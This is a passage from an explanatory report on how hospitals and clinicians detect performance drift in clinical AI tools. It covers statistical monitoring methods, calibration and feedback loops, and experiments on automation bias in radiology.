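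Disagreement with the tool is a poor sign of dataset shift on its own, because clinicians disagree with some tools all the time. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at a Boston hospital said they often disagreed with the sepsis flag and didn't think they had ever caught a new case because of it. Frequent disagreement is expected if only about one alert in seven is correct, as in the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model. A change in how often the clinician disagrees might indicate a shift, but that is hard to judge from memory. If the share of correct alerts fell from one in seven to one in fourteen, it would take about 120 alerts to detect the drop reliably.

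### How many patients it takes

The same problem arises with missed cases. Suppose a tool used to flag 80% of patients with a disease and now flags only 60%. How many patients with the disease would a clinician have to see before they could tell the drop from bad luck?

The answer depends on how often the clinician is willing to be wrong. Say they accept a 5% chance of reporting a tool that is still fine (a one-sided test at the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of catching the drop if it is real (80% power). The usual approximation for the number of patients is:

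n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The two square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at sensitivities of 80% and 60%.

The clinician would count how many of 29 patients with the disease the tool missed, and report the tool if it missed ten or more. A tool with 80% sensitivity misses about six of 29 on average, and misses ten or more only about 5% of the time. A tool with 60% sensitivity misses about 12 on average, and ten or more about 79% of the time.

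A clinician who sees one such patient a week would need 29 weeks, but 20 colleagues who each see one a week and pool their cases would need about a week and a half.

Before then, individual experience can easily mislead. After four weeks, 18% of clinicians using the sound tool will have seen it miss at least two of their four patients, compared with 52% of those using the worse one. In a group of 20 using the sound tool, three or four will therefore have reason to complain about it. If the tool has declined, two or three of the 20 will have seen it catch every case.

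Larger failures show up much sooner. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford Hospital, among others. One model's sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42% to under 1%. Six missed cases in a row would be good reason for suspicion, because a model with the old sensitivity would miss six in a row only about 4% of the time.

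These calculations assume that missed cases become known. With sepsis they often do, because the patient gets visibly worse within hours or days. If only half the misses came to light, the tool's sensitivity among known cases would seem to fall from 89% to 75%, and the clinician would need about 41 known cases to detect the drop. If no misses came to light, every known case would be one that the tool flagged, so its sensitivity would seem to be 100% before and after the shift, however many patients the clinician saw.

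### False alarms and misses

After a false alarm, someone examines the patient, finds nothing and remembers the wasted time. When the tool misses a case, it shows no alert, so a clinician finds out only by making the diagnosis without the tool's help or when the patient deteriorates.

In the hypothetical clinic from the previous section, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the tool raises 170 alerts, 80 of them correct. If its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, it will raise 150 alerts, 60 of them correct. The share of alerts that are correct falls only from 47% to 40%, but the tool now misses 40 patients instead of 20, and they are among the 850 it did not flag. Staff may notice only that there are slightly fewer alerts, which few people complain about.

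The edema failure at Stanford would also have been hard to notice. Of the 720 X-rays from the hospital, 121 showed edema, and the model flagged one of them. At its old sensitivity, it would have flagged about 51. Without a second reading, the results would have looked much like a run of patients without edema.

Rule-based alerts can also appear when they shouldn't or fail to appear when they should. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults, some of each kind. One of those interviewed in Boston called false positives tolerable for more serious conditions, so clinicians may put up with extra false alarms for a while if the disease is serious enough.

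Some shaky evidence suggests that people accept an AI's misses more readily than its false alarms. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants judged X-rays with the help of an AI, and independent radiologists supplied the correct answers. On the 27 clear-cut images, participants accepted the AI's error in 7.8% of cases, and all of these errors were misses. But when borderline images were included and the mildest grade of disease was counted as healthy, most of the errors that participants accepted were false alarms (247 of 354).

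Clinicians will therefore tend to report shifts that raise the number of alerts. The nurses in Michigan complained because the sepsis model sent too many alerts during the pandemic. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to stop sending alerts, they would have had much less reason to complain.

### Do explanations reveal a faulty model?

Many image-reading tools come with an explanation, usually a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. If a model relies on the wrong thing, such as traces the scanner leaves in the image, a heatmap might show this on the first patient, without anyone having to count cases.

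Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomized study that *JAMA* published in 2023. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The first two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, the next six came with an AI's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

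Three of the six AI cases used predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

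| Change from baseline accuracy (73.0%) | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the accurate ones raised it, and the heatmaps made little difference. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about two points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heatmaps were meant to be obvious, because they highlighted only areas unrelated to the condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mostly because clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have, which lowered specificity.

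The study was an online survey, and its participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Each saw only three biased predictions, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would have spotted the bias over several months. On a ward for the elderly, someone might well have noticed that the AI suspected pneumonia in nearly everyone. But a heatmap is supposed to make the flaw visible in a single case, and the study's results on that are discouraging.

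Later work has not shown that explaining an AI's predictions makes clinicians more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also got a heatmap, but this last gain was not statistically significant. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of explanation in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Their model estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image and showed which parts of earlier images it resembled. The explanations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the ten clinicians, some of whom did better with them and others worse. Nor did they significantly help the clinicians tell good estimates from bad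 ones, but they did make them slightly more confident. This second sample was small, and neither experiment used a deliberately faulty model.

Chapagai and colleagues came closest to testing heatmaps under dataset shift. They ran their two models on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, and compared the results with known diagnoses. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were wrong. The researchers then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, since a map that points elsewhere should be a warning. This hardly ever helped, because wrong flags usually came with heatmaps as plausible as those for correct ones. They explain that false alarms also come from strong apparent evidence of disease in the chest. They did not study how radiologists would use the maps, but radiologists could hardly spot errors from maps that look this plausible.

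### Do confidence scores help?

The same study found the models' own confidence only modestly more useful. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between a model's score and the decision threshold. A correct flag had higher confidence than a wrong one 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Hanoi, 57% of one model's flags were wrong. A clinician who trusted only the more confident half of those flags would still have been wrong 42% of the time.

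Confidence scores might be more useful if they came with reasons. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reconstructs each patient's data from an internal summary. The reconstruction is poor when the patient is unlike those in the development data, and the size of the error, weighted by how much each input matters to the prediction, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The software also shows which inputs contributed most to the uncertainty. In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, and the largest source of uncertainty was the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist remarked that one would have to know how much he smoked, which a doctor can ask. In the team's user study, medical experts were more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones when they saw these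 explanations than when they saw the uncertainty score alone. It would be good for independent researchers to repeat the study with patients from a new hospital.

Another option is for the software to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong and tell the clinician that it has done so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions as in the earlier study. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the software withheld every wrong prediction (and a few correct ones), which no real system could do. These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction:

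| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Clinicians had to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, yet many apparently still took it as a sign that the patient did not have it. Missed treatment rose 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

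## What statistical monitoring adds and misses

Statistical monitoring pools the cases that clinicians see one at a time. Researchers who checked the original version of Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, hospitals had been using the model routinely without anyone recognizing how badly it performed.

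A hospital can monitor a tool's inputs, its outputs or its performance:

| What the hospital monitors | Examples | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, blood results, image brightness | A stored sample of older inputs |
| Outputs | Alert rate, spread of scores | A record of past scores |
| Performance | Calibration, sensitivity, positive predictive value | Confirmed outcomes |

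A model's performance matters most to patients, but measuring it requires finding out who really had the disease, while its inputs and outputs are available as soon as it runs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should test separately whether the data have changed and whether the model has got worse, since one can happen without the other.

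### Comparing this month's patients with last year's

A two-sample test can detect a change in inputs. It estimates how often two samples from the same population would differ by at least as much as the observed samples do.

A hospital can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether its patients' ages have changed. Suppose it compares 200 patients from last year with 200 from this month. For every age, it calculates the share of each sample that is that age or younger, then finds the age at which the two shares differ most. If that age is 60, and the shares are 40% for last year and 55% for this month, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the size of each sample. With 200 patients per sample, the limit is 13.6 points, so the gap triggers an alarm. With only 100 per sample, the limit would be 19.2 points,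 and the same gap would not be significant.

A model with 91 inputs would need 91 of these tests, and four or five of them would raise a false alarm each month even if nothing had changed. Researchers therefore often compress each patient's data into a shorter list of numbers and run a single test on the whole list. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a formula for how similar any two patients are:

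MMD² = average similarity among old patients + average similarity among new patients − 2 × average similarity between old and new patients

If the two groups come from the same population, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To see how large the MMD can get by chance, the software shuffles all the patients into two random groups and recomputes it, say, 999 times. If ten of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (10 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.011.

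These tests can detect input changes that come with worse model performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes software that checks on X-rays whether a feeding tube is in the right place. The software's monitor, which included a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, raised an alarm when the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's machines. The model's AUC was also lower on those images.

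### A control chart for alerts

Factories use control charts to notice when a machine starts producing too many faulty parts, and a hospital can use one for its alert rate. The hypothetical clinic from earlier sections has 1,000 patients a month, and its tool normally raises 170 alerts. The clinic draws a centre line at 17% and a limit on either side:

17% ± 3 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 1,000) = 13.4% to 20.6%

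Each month it plots the new alert rate. By chance alone, a point will fall outside the limits in about three of every 1,000 months, so a month with fewer than 134 or more than 206 alerts deserves an investigation.

This chart would have caught both shifts that led to the same complaint about false alarms. The tool raised 114 alerts when the disease became rarer and 350 with the new scanner. But when sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the tool missed twice as many patients, and the 150 alerts it raised were well within the limits. Many charts have an additional rule that eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line count as an alarm. That rule would probably catch the drop in sensitivity, but only after eight months.

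*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions that control charts come from manufacturing, where the data are much more uniform than in a hospital. The formula above accounts only for chance variation, so an ordinary flu season can push the alert rate outside the limits. Drawing a separate chart for each machine also helps. In Scotland, four mammography machines got their software upgrade on different dates, and a single chart for all four would have shown a gradual rise in recalls instead of four jumps.

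### Calibration over time

To check calibration, a hospital adds up the predicted risks of all the patients in a month and compares the total with the number of events that later occur. If 1,000 patients go home with an average predicted readmission risk of 10%, the expected total is 100 readmissions. If 130 patients come back, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions is 1.3. If the predictions were accurate, the count would usually fall between about 81 and 119, so the model is probably underestimating the risk.

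The ratio should also be close to 1 within each band of risk. Suppose the model gives 500 patients a 5% risk and another 500 a 15% risk, and 50 patients from each group come back. The overall ratio is 1, but the actual risk in each group was 10%, so the model underestimated the first group's risk by half and overestimated the second's by half.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, calculated the monthly ratio of observed to predicted readmissions for a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio varied without a trend for two and a half years from January 2018, then may have started to fall in the last year of the study. A fall could mean that the model's calibration was getting worse or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

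They also followed a Vanderbilt model that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. For most of its first year or so, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who was truly at risk. In February 2021 the number jumped, and the monthly median afterwards was 136. It rose because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the number was 22. Someone who saw the chart but didn't know about the change could easily have switched off a model that still worked about as well as before for the patients it was built for.

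### Seven hospitals in Toronto

The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues, which found no shift after the troponin upgrade, is one of the larger tests of monitoring without outcome data. It used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medicine wards of seven hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, the model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks.

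The researchers tried several ways of compressing the data and several statistical tests on artificial shifts. The best combination used the model's predictions as the compressed data and compared them using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They then applied this combination to real differences between patient groups. It detected shifts for patients under 65, with larger shifts for younger groups, and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals, but not for men or women. It also detected a shift when a model from community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not the reverse.

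Whether a shift was detected during COVID-19 depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but comparing 14 days at a time showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Some of the shifts made predictions worse for at least some patients. After doctors changed how often they ordered the heart failure and clot tests, the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. For patients with nervous system diseases, it fell by 0.26 after the change in how often doctors ordered heart failure tests.

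The researchers simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule, especially with the most recent 60 days of data. The paper reports that retraining improved AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The figure may be a misprint. The study supports the claim that retraining helped, but doesn't reliably show by how much. No hospital used the updated model on patients.

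### The first COVID-19 wave in Mississauga

An earlier study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), compared monitoring the data with monitoring performance. It used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers tracked the average AUC of a model for detecting 14 findings and ran an MMD test on a combination of compressed images and model outputs.

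COVID-19 changed the X-rays in ways that were obvious to radiologists, but the AUC hardly moved, so tracking performance alone would not have revealed the change. The MMD test detected it, though with a delay.

The model may have coped with the new patients, so this does not prove that it was failing. Or the AUC may have been too coarse to show a failure, since it was an average over 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of patients from each of two hospital sites. The overall measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for some individual findings changed more.

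The MMD test also had weaknesses. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference and worry that such monitoring could protect some groups of patients less than others. With samples of 500 images, the test missed even a 50% increase in men. A large radiology service might take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one could need months to take that many.

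Kore and colleagues also describe how a change in patients can make a performance check inaccurate. Suppose a hospital's patients are 90% men, so it checks the tool on 90 men and 10 women each month. If the tool is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the check will show an error rate of 9.2%. If the patients later become 90% women, the real error rate will rise to 18.8%, but the same check will still show 9.2%. With an alarm that detects changes in the tool's inputs, the hospital would know to change its sample.

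### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

A change in a model's inputs can leave its scores unchanged. Suppose the score is 3 × a + 0 × b. If b doubles in every patient, a test on the inputs will correctly raise an alarm, but all the scores will stay the same. A test on the troponin values in Toronto would probably also have raised an alarm after the upgrade.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can raise an alarm when a model's scores have not changed. The researchers tested two published chest X-ray models. Each turns an image into 1,024 numbers, its internal representation, which a final layer combines into scores. The researchers changed the representation only in ways that do not affect the scores. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the scores raised none.

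They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as by blurring or rotating them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score monitor in 52%. To see which alarms meant harm, the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what turned out to be true. Changes in the outputs helped to predict how much the Brier score would worsen, but changes in the representation did no better than a guess based on the average harm from other kinds of alteration. For losses in AUC, however, a representation signal gave the best predictions, so the most useful monitor depends on which kind of harm concerns a hospital. The alterations were artificial, and both models had AUCs below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance.

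A monitor can also miss a harmful change. In a follow-up with two other models, the researchers added a constant to every patient's scores. The larger shifts worsened the Brier score. The score monitor detected them, but the representation monitor raised no alarms.

In a concept shift, even the scores can look normal. For example, the bacteria behind many sepsis cases might become resistant to the usual antibiotic. Patients would arrive with the same temperatures and blood results as before, and a model would still give them a 10% risk of dying, but 20% of them would die. Because the inputs and scores would look the same, the hospital could only discover the problem by counting deaths.

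### When a successful alert makes the model look wrong

Outcomes are often known late, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. For example, a hospital with a model that predicts 30-day survival could check how well it predicts five-day survival. This is only a proxy, since the model could remain good at predicting early deaths while getting worse at predicting later ones.

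Outcomes may also be missing for some patients. If doctors order a scan only for patients whom the tool flags, the hospital learns how many alerts were correct but not how many cases the tool missed. In the London mammography deployment, the missing outcomes were instead among the women whom only the AI had flagged.

Monitoring can count a useful warning as an error when a doctor acts on it and prevents the predicted event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If a doctor sees the warning and gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

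Suppose such a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others would develop low blood pressure. Now suppose doctors treat every flagged patient:

| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Events among the 900 others | 18 | 18 | 18 |
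| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The AUC here treats the alert as a score with only two values. The model is equally good in all three columns, but with the best treatment its AUC makes it look hardly better than chance. If the hospital retrained it on the data in the last column, the new model would learn that these patients have a 4% risk. It would stop flagging them, doctors would stop treating them early, and 40 of them would have low blood pressure again.

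*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models whose measured performance holds up while their use harms patients. If doctors treat patients less aggressively because a model predicts they will die, more of them will die, and the predictions will look right. The paper also finds that a drop in a model's ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign that its use is helping them.

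One option is to withhold the output for some randomly chosen patients and measure the model's performance on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* compares this to a randomized trial that never ends, and points out the ethical problem with withholding the output once clinicians depend on the tool. In the example, if the alert were withheld for 10 of the 100 high-risk patients, four of them would have events instead of two, because the treatment prevents half of all events. Two patients would be harmed to get an estimate based on ten people. Running the model in silent mode before launch avoids this trade-off, but it can't show how the model performs a year later.

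### Overrides and disagreements as data

Clinicians judge a tool's advice long before outcomes are known, and a hospital can record those judgements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of overrides among the signals to monitor, along with alert rates, IT tickets and the time staff take to process an output. It leaves interpretation to senior clinicians and safety teams, who must distinguish real drift from random variation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also includes physicians' overrides in its monitoring plan.

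In the hypothetical clinic, 90 of the 170 monthly alerts are false. If clinicians overrode exactly those, the override rate would be 53%. With the new scanner it would rise to 77%, and a control chart would show this within a month. A rise on only one ward or machine would be especially informative, but spotting it requires good records. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (Sconfienza, 2026) recommends storing the tool's version, a log of how users interacted with it, the version of the imaging protocol, and any disagreements between readers.

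Override data have two large gaps. They show little about missed cases, because nobody can override an alert that never appeared. And if clinicians accept whatever the tool recommends without judging it for themselves, the override rate can stay low while the tool gets worse.

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) write in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that hospitals have long relied by default on clinicians' unprompted complaints. They want to keep complaints as a last resort, because patients may be harmed before anyone complains and users who have seen a tool fail are slow to trust it again. But complaints can reveal problems that a performance monitor can't, such as an accurate prediction that now arrives too late to be useful.

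### When no radiologist reads the normal X-rays

Disagreements between radiologists and an AI are more informative than overrides of alerts, because a radiologist who reads every image will also notice abnormalities that the AI has missed. Hospitals can't collect this data if the AI works alone.

In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider a UK system in which an AI would report normal chest X-rays without a human reader and radiologists would report the rest. The country is short of radiologists, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. UK rules currently forbid this system because a human must sign off each report. In studies with thresholds tuned for this use, AI tools have had sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%.

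Radiology departments normally check quality by comparing readings of the same image. If no radiologist reads the X-rays that the AI calls normal, there is no second reading to compare with the AI's. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm would make up for this, since staff rarely report incidents with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays.

The selection would have to be large. Suppose the AI calls 10,000 X-rays normal in a year and 0.5% of them are abnormal. If radiologists read 500 of them, they will find two or three errors on average. If the error rate doubles to 1%, they will find about five. A department that investigates when it finds six or more errors would raise a false alarm in about 4% of years, but it would notice the doubling only about 38% of the time. If a radiologist read every image, they could catch any of the 50 additional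 errors.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals with machine learning tools evaluated or monitored them after installation. This figure seems to count only hospitals that did so for all or most of their models. Including those that monitored just a few raises it to 79%. That year, 70.7% evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 56.9% checked them for bias. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly control chart to a single review.

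Other sources suggest that much monitoring is informal. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* says that radiology departments frequently rely on users' comments, occasional audits and incident reports. Manufacturers don't necessarily monitor their tools either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

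Even well-equipped hospitals are still working out how to monitor their models. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team there has only recently focused more on monitoring them, with few published accounts of practical experience to learn from. Small hospitals also see too few patients to tell drift from chance variation. Davis and colleagues (2022) proposed that these hospitals pool their data through the regional networks that already exchange patient records.

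## How clinicians rely on AI advice

Hospitals that monitor AI tools informally depend on clinicians to notice when a tool is wrong, which clinicians can do only if they still judge each patient themselves. In experiments, doctors often follow wrong advice but also reject a fair amount of correct advice, so telling them to trust the tool less could make their decisions worse.

### One X-ray, four readings

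A 70-year-old man has a chest X-ray after a fall. It shows an old scar on the lung, a broken rib and a small tumour. The hospital's AI wrongly flags the scar as pneumonia, correctly flags the rib and does not flag the tumour. Four doctors read the image with the AI's marks on it:

| | Scar, flagged as pneumonia | Broken rib, flagged correctly | Tumour, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ahmed | Treats it as pneumonia | Accepts the flag | Finds it |
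| Dr Berg | Rejects the flag | Accepts the flag | Misses it |
| Dr Costa | Rejects the flag | Rejects the flag | Finds it |
| Dr Diaz | Rejects the flag | Accepts the flag | Finds it |

Dr Ahmed had seen the same scar on last year's X-ray but prescribed antibiotics because the AI had flagged pneumonia. Dr Berg checked the two flags, stopped looking, and missed a tumour she would have found if she had read the image without AI. Both mistakes are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence (a commission error, like Dr Ahmed's) or to miss what the system does not flag (an omission error, like Dr Berg's).

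Dr Costa dismissed the AI's correct finding of a broken rib because it had wrongly flagged ribs before. This is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. Only Dr Diaz showed appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Dr Berg's mistake probably came from automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. Complacency doesn't always lead to an error. If the man had not had a tumour, she would have looked just as briefly and all her answers would have been right. A researcher would have had to track where she looked to detect the complacency.

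### Why agreement is not evidence of bias

A clinician who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion without it. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Even if the doctor never sees the AI's answers, the two will agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%.

To measure bias, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the advice. One method is to record the clinician's decision before and after the advice, then count how often clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies in various medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

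Even this count can include sensible decisions. Suppose the doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and the AI in 90, again independently. They will disagree in 26 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who knows nothing else about these cases should switch to the AI's answer every time. Switching would raise the number of correct answers from 80 to 90, but it would also turn eight correct answers into wrong ones. A doctor who makes the best use of the advice can therefore still have a rate of 8%.

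Clinicians' reasons for changing their minds also differ. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. BI-RADS is a standard scale for classifying breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. When residents changed the category, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A clinician who looks at an image again because the AI flagged something is using the tool as intended, even if they end up agreeing with it.

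### Computer-aided mammography

Radiologists worked with automated prompts long before current AI tools. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes how computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious regions on a mammogram so that the reader could look at them again. This was attractive because fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, and tired or distracted readers miss some early signs.

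The early results were mixed. In the 2003 paper *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read old mammograms from 120 women. Screening had found nothing in these women, but 31 developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%. Sensitivity rose for 17 of the 19 radiologists, and all 19 recalled more women.

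Other studies found that CAD made some readers miss more cancers. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, average sensitivity fell from 78% to 72% among four radiologists with less than ten years of experience and rose from 69% to 76% among three with more experience. With groups this small, chance could explain the differences. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a much larger study from 2015, which covered 271 radiologists, 66 facilities and more than 300,000 women. That study found no benefit from CAD and significantly lower sensitivity. By then, American radiologists were using CAD for more than 70% of screening examinations. The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether radiologists had started to treat unmarked areas as safe.

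Current AI has done better in screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Any automation bias in MASAI did not cancel out the benefit of an AI that was usually right. To measure how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong, researchers have to show them many more errors than routine screening would.

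### When the suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what appeared to be an AI. The researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the tool, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
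|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct but a large difference when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that put a finding in a higher, more worrying category than the true one. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said it was surprising that the suggestions had misled even highly experienced radiologists.

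The study shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would do so in practice. The tool was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, a far higher share than for tools in clinical use. The figures for the very experienced group come from five people and only 60 readings with wrong suggestions.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not measured how well the radiologists did without AI. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

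Experience offered more protection against wrong AI advice in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The AI had flagged aneurysms on some scans that had none. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

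Incorrect advice may mislead physicians whether or not they think it comes from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians all received the same incorrect advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others were told it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups.

### When the AI does not flag a cancer

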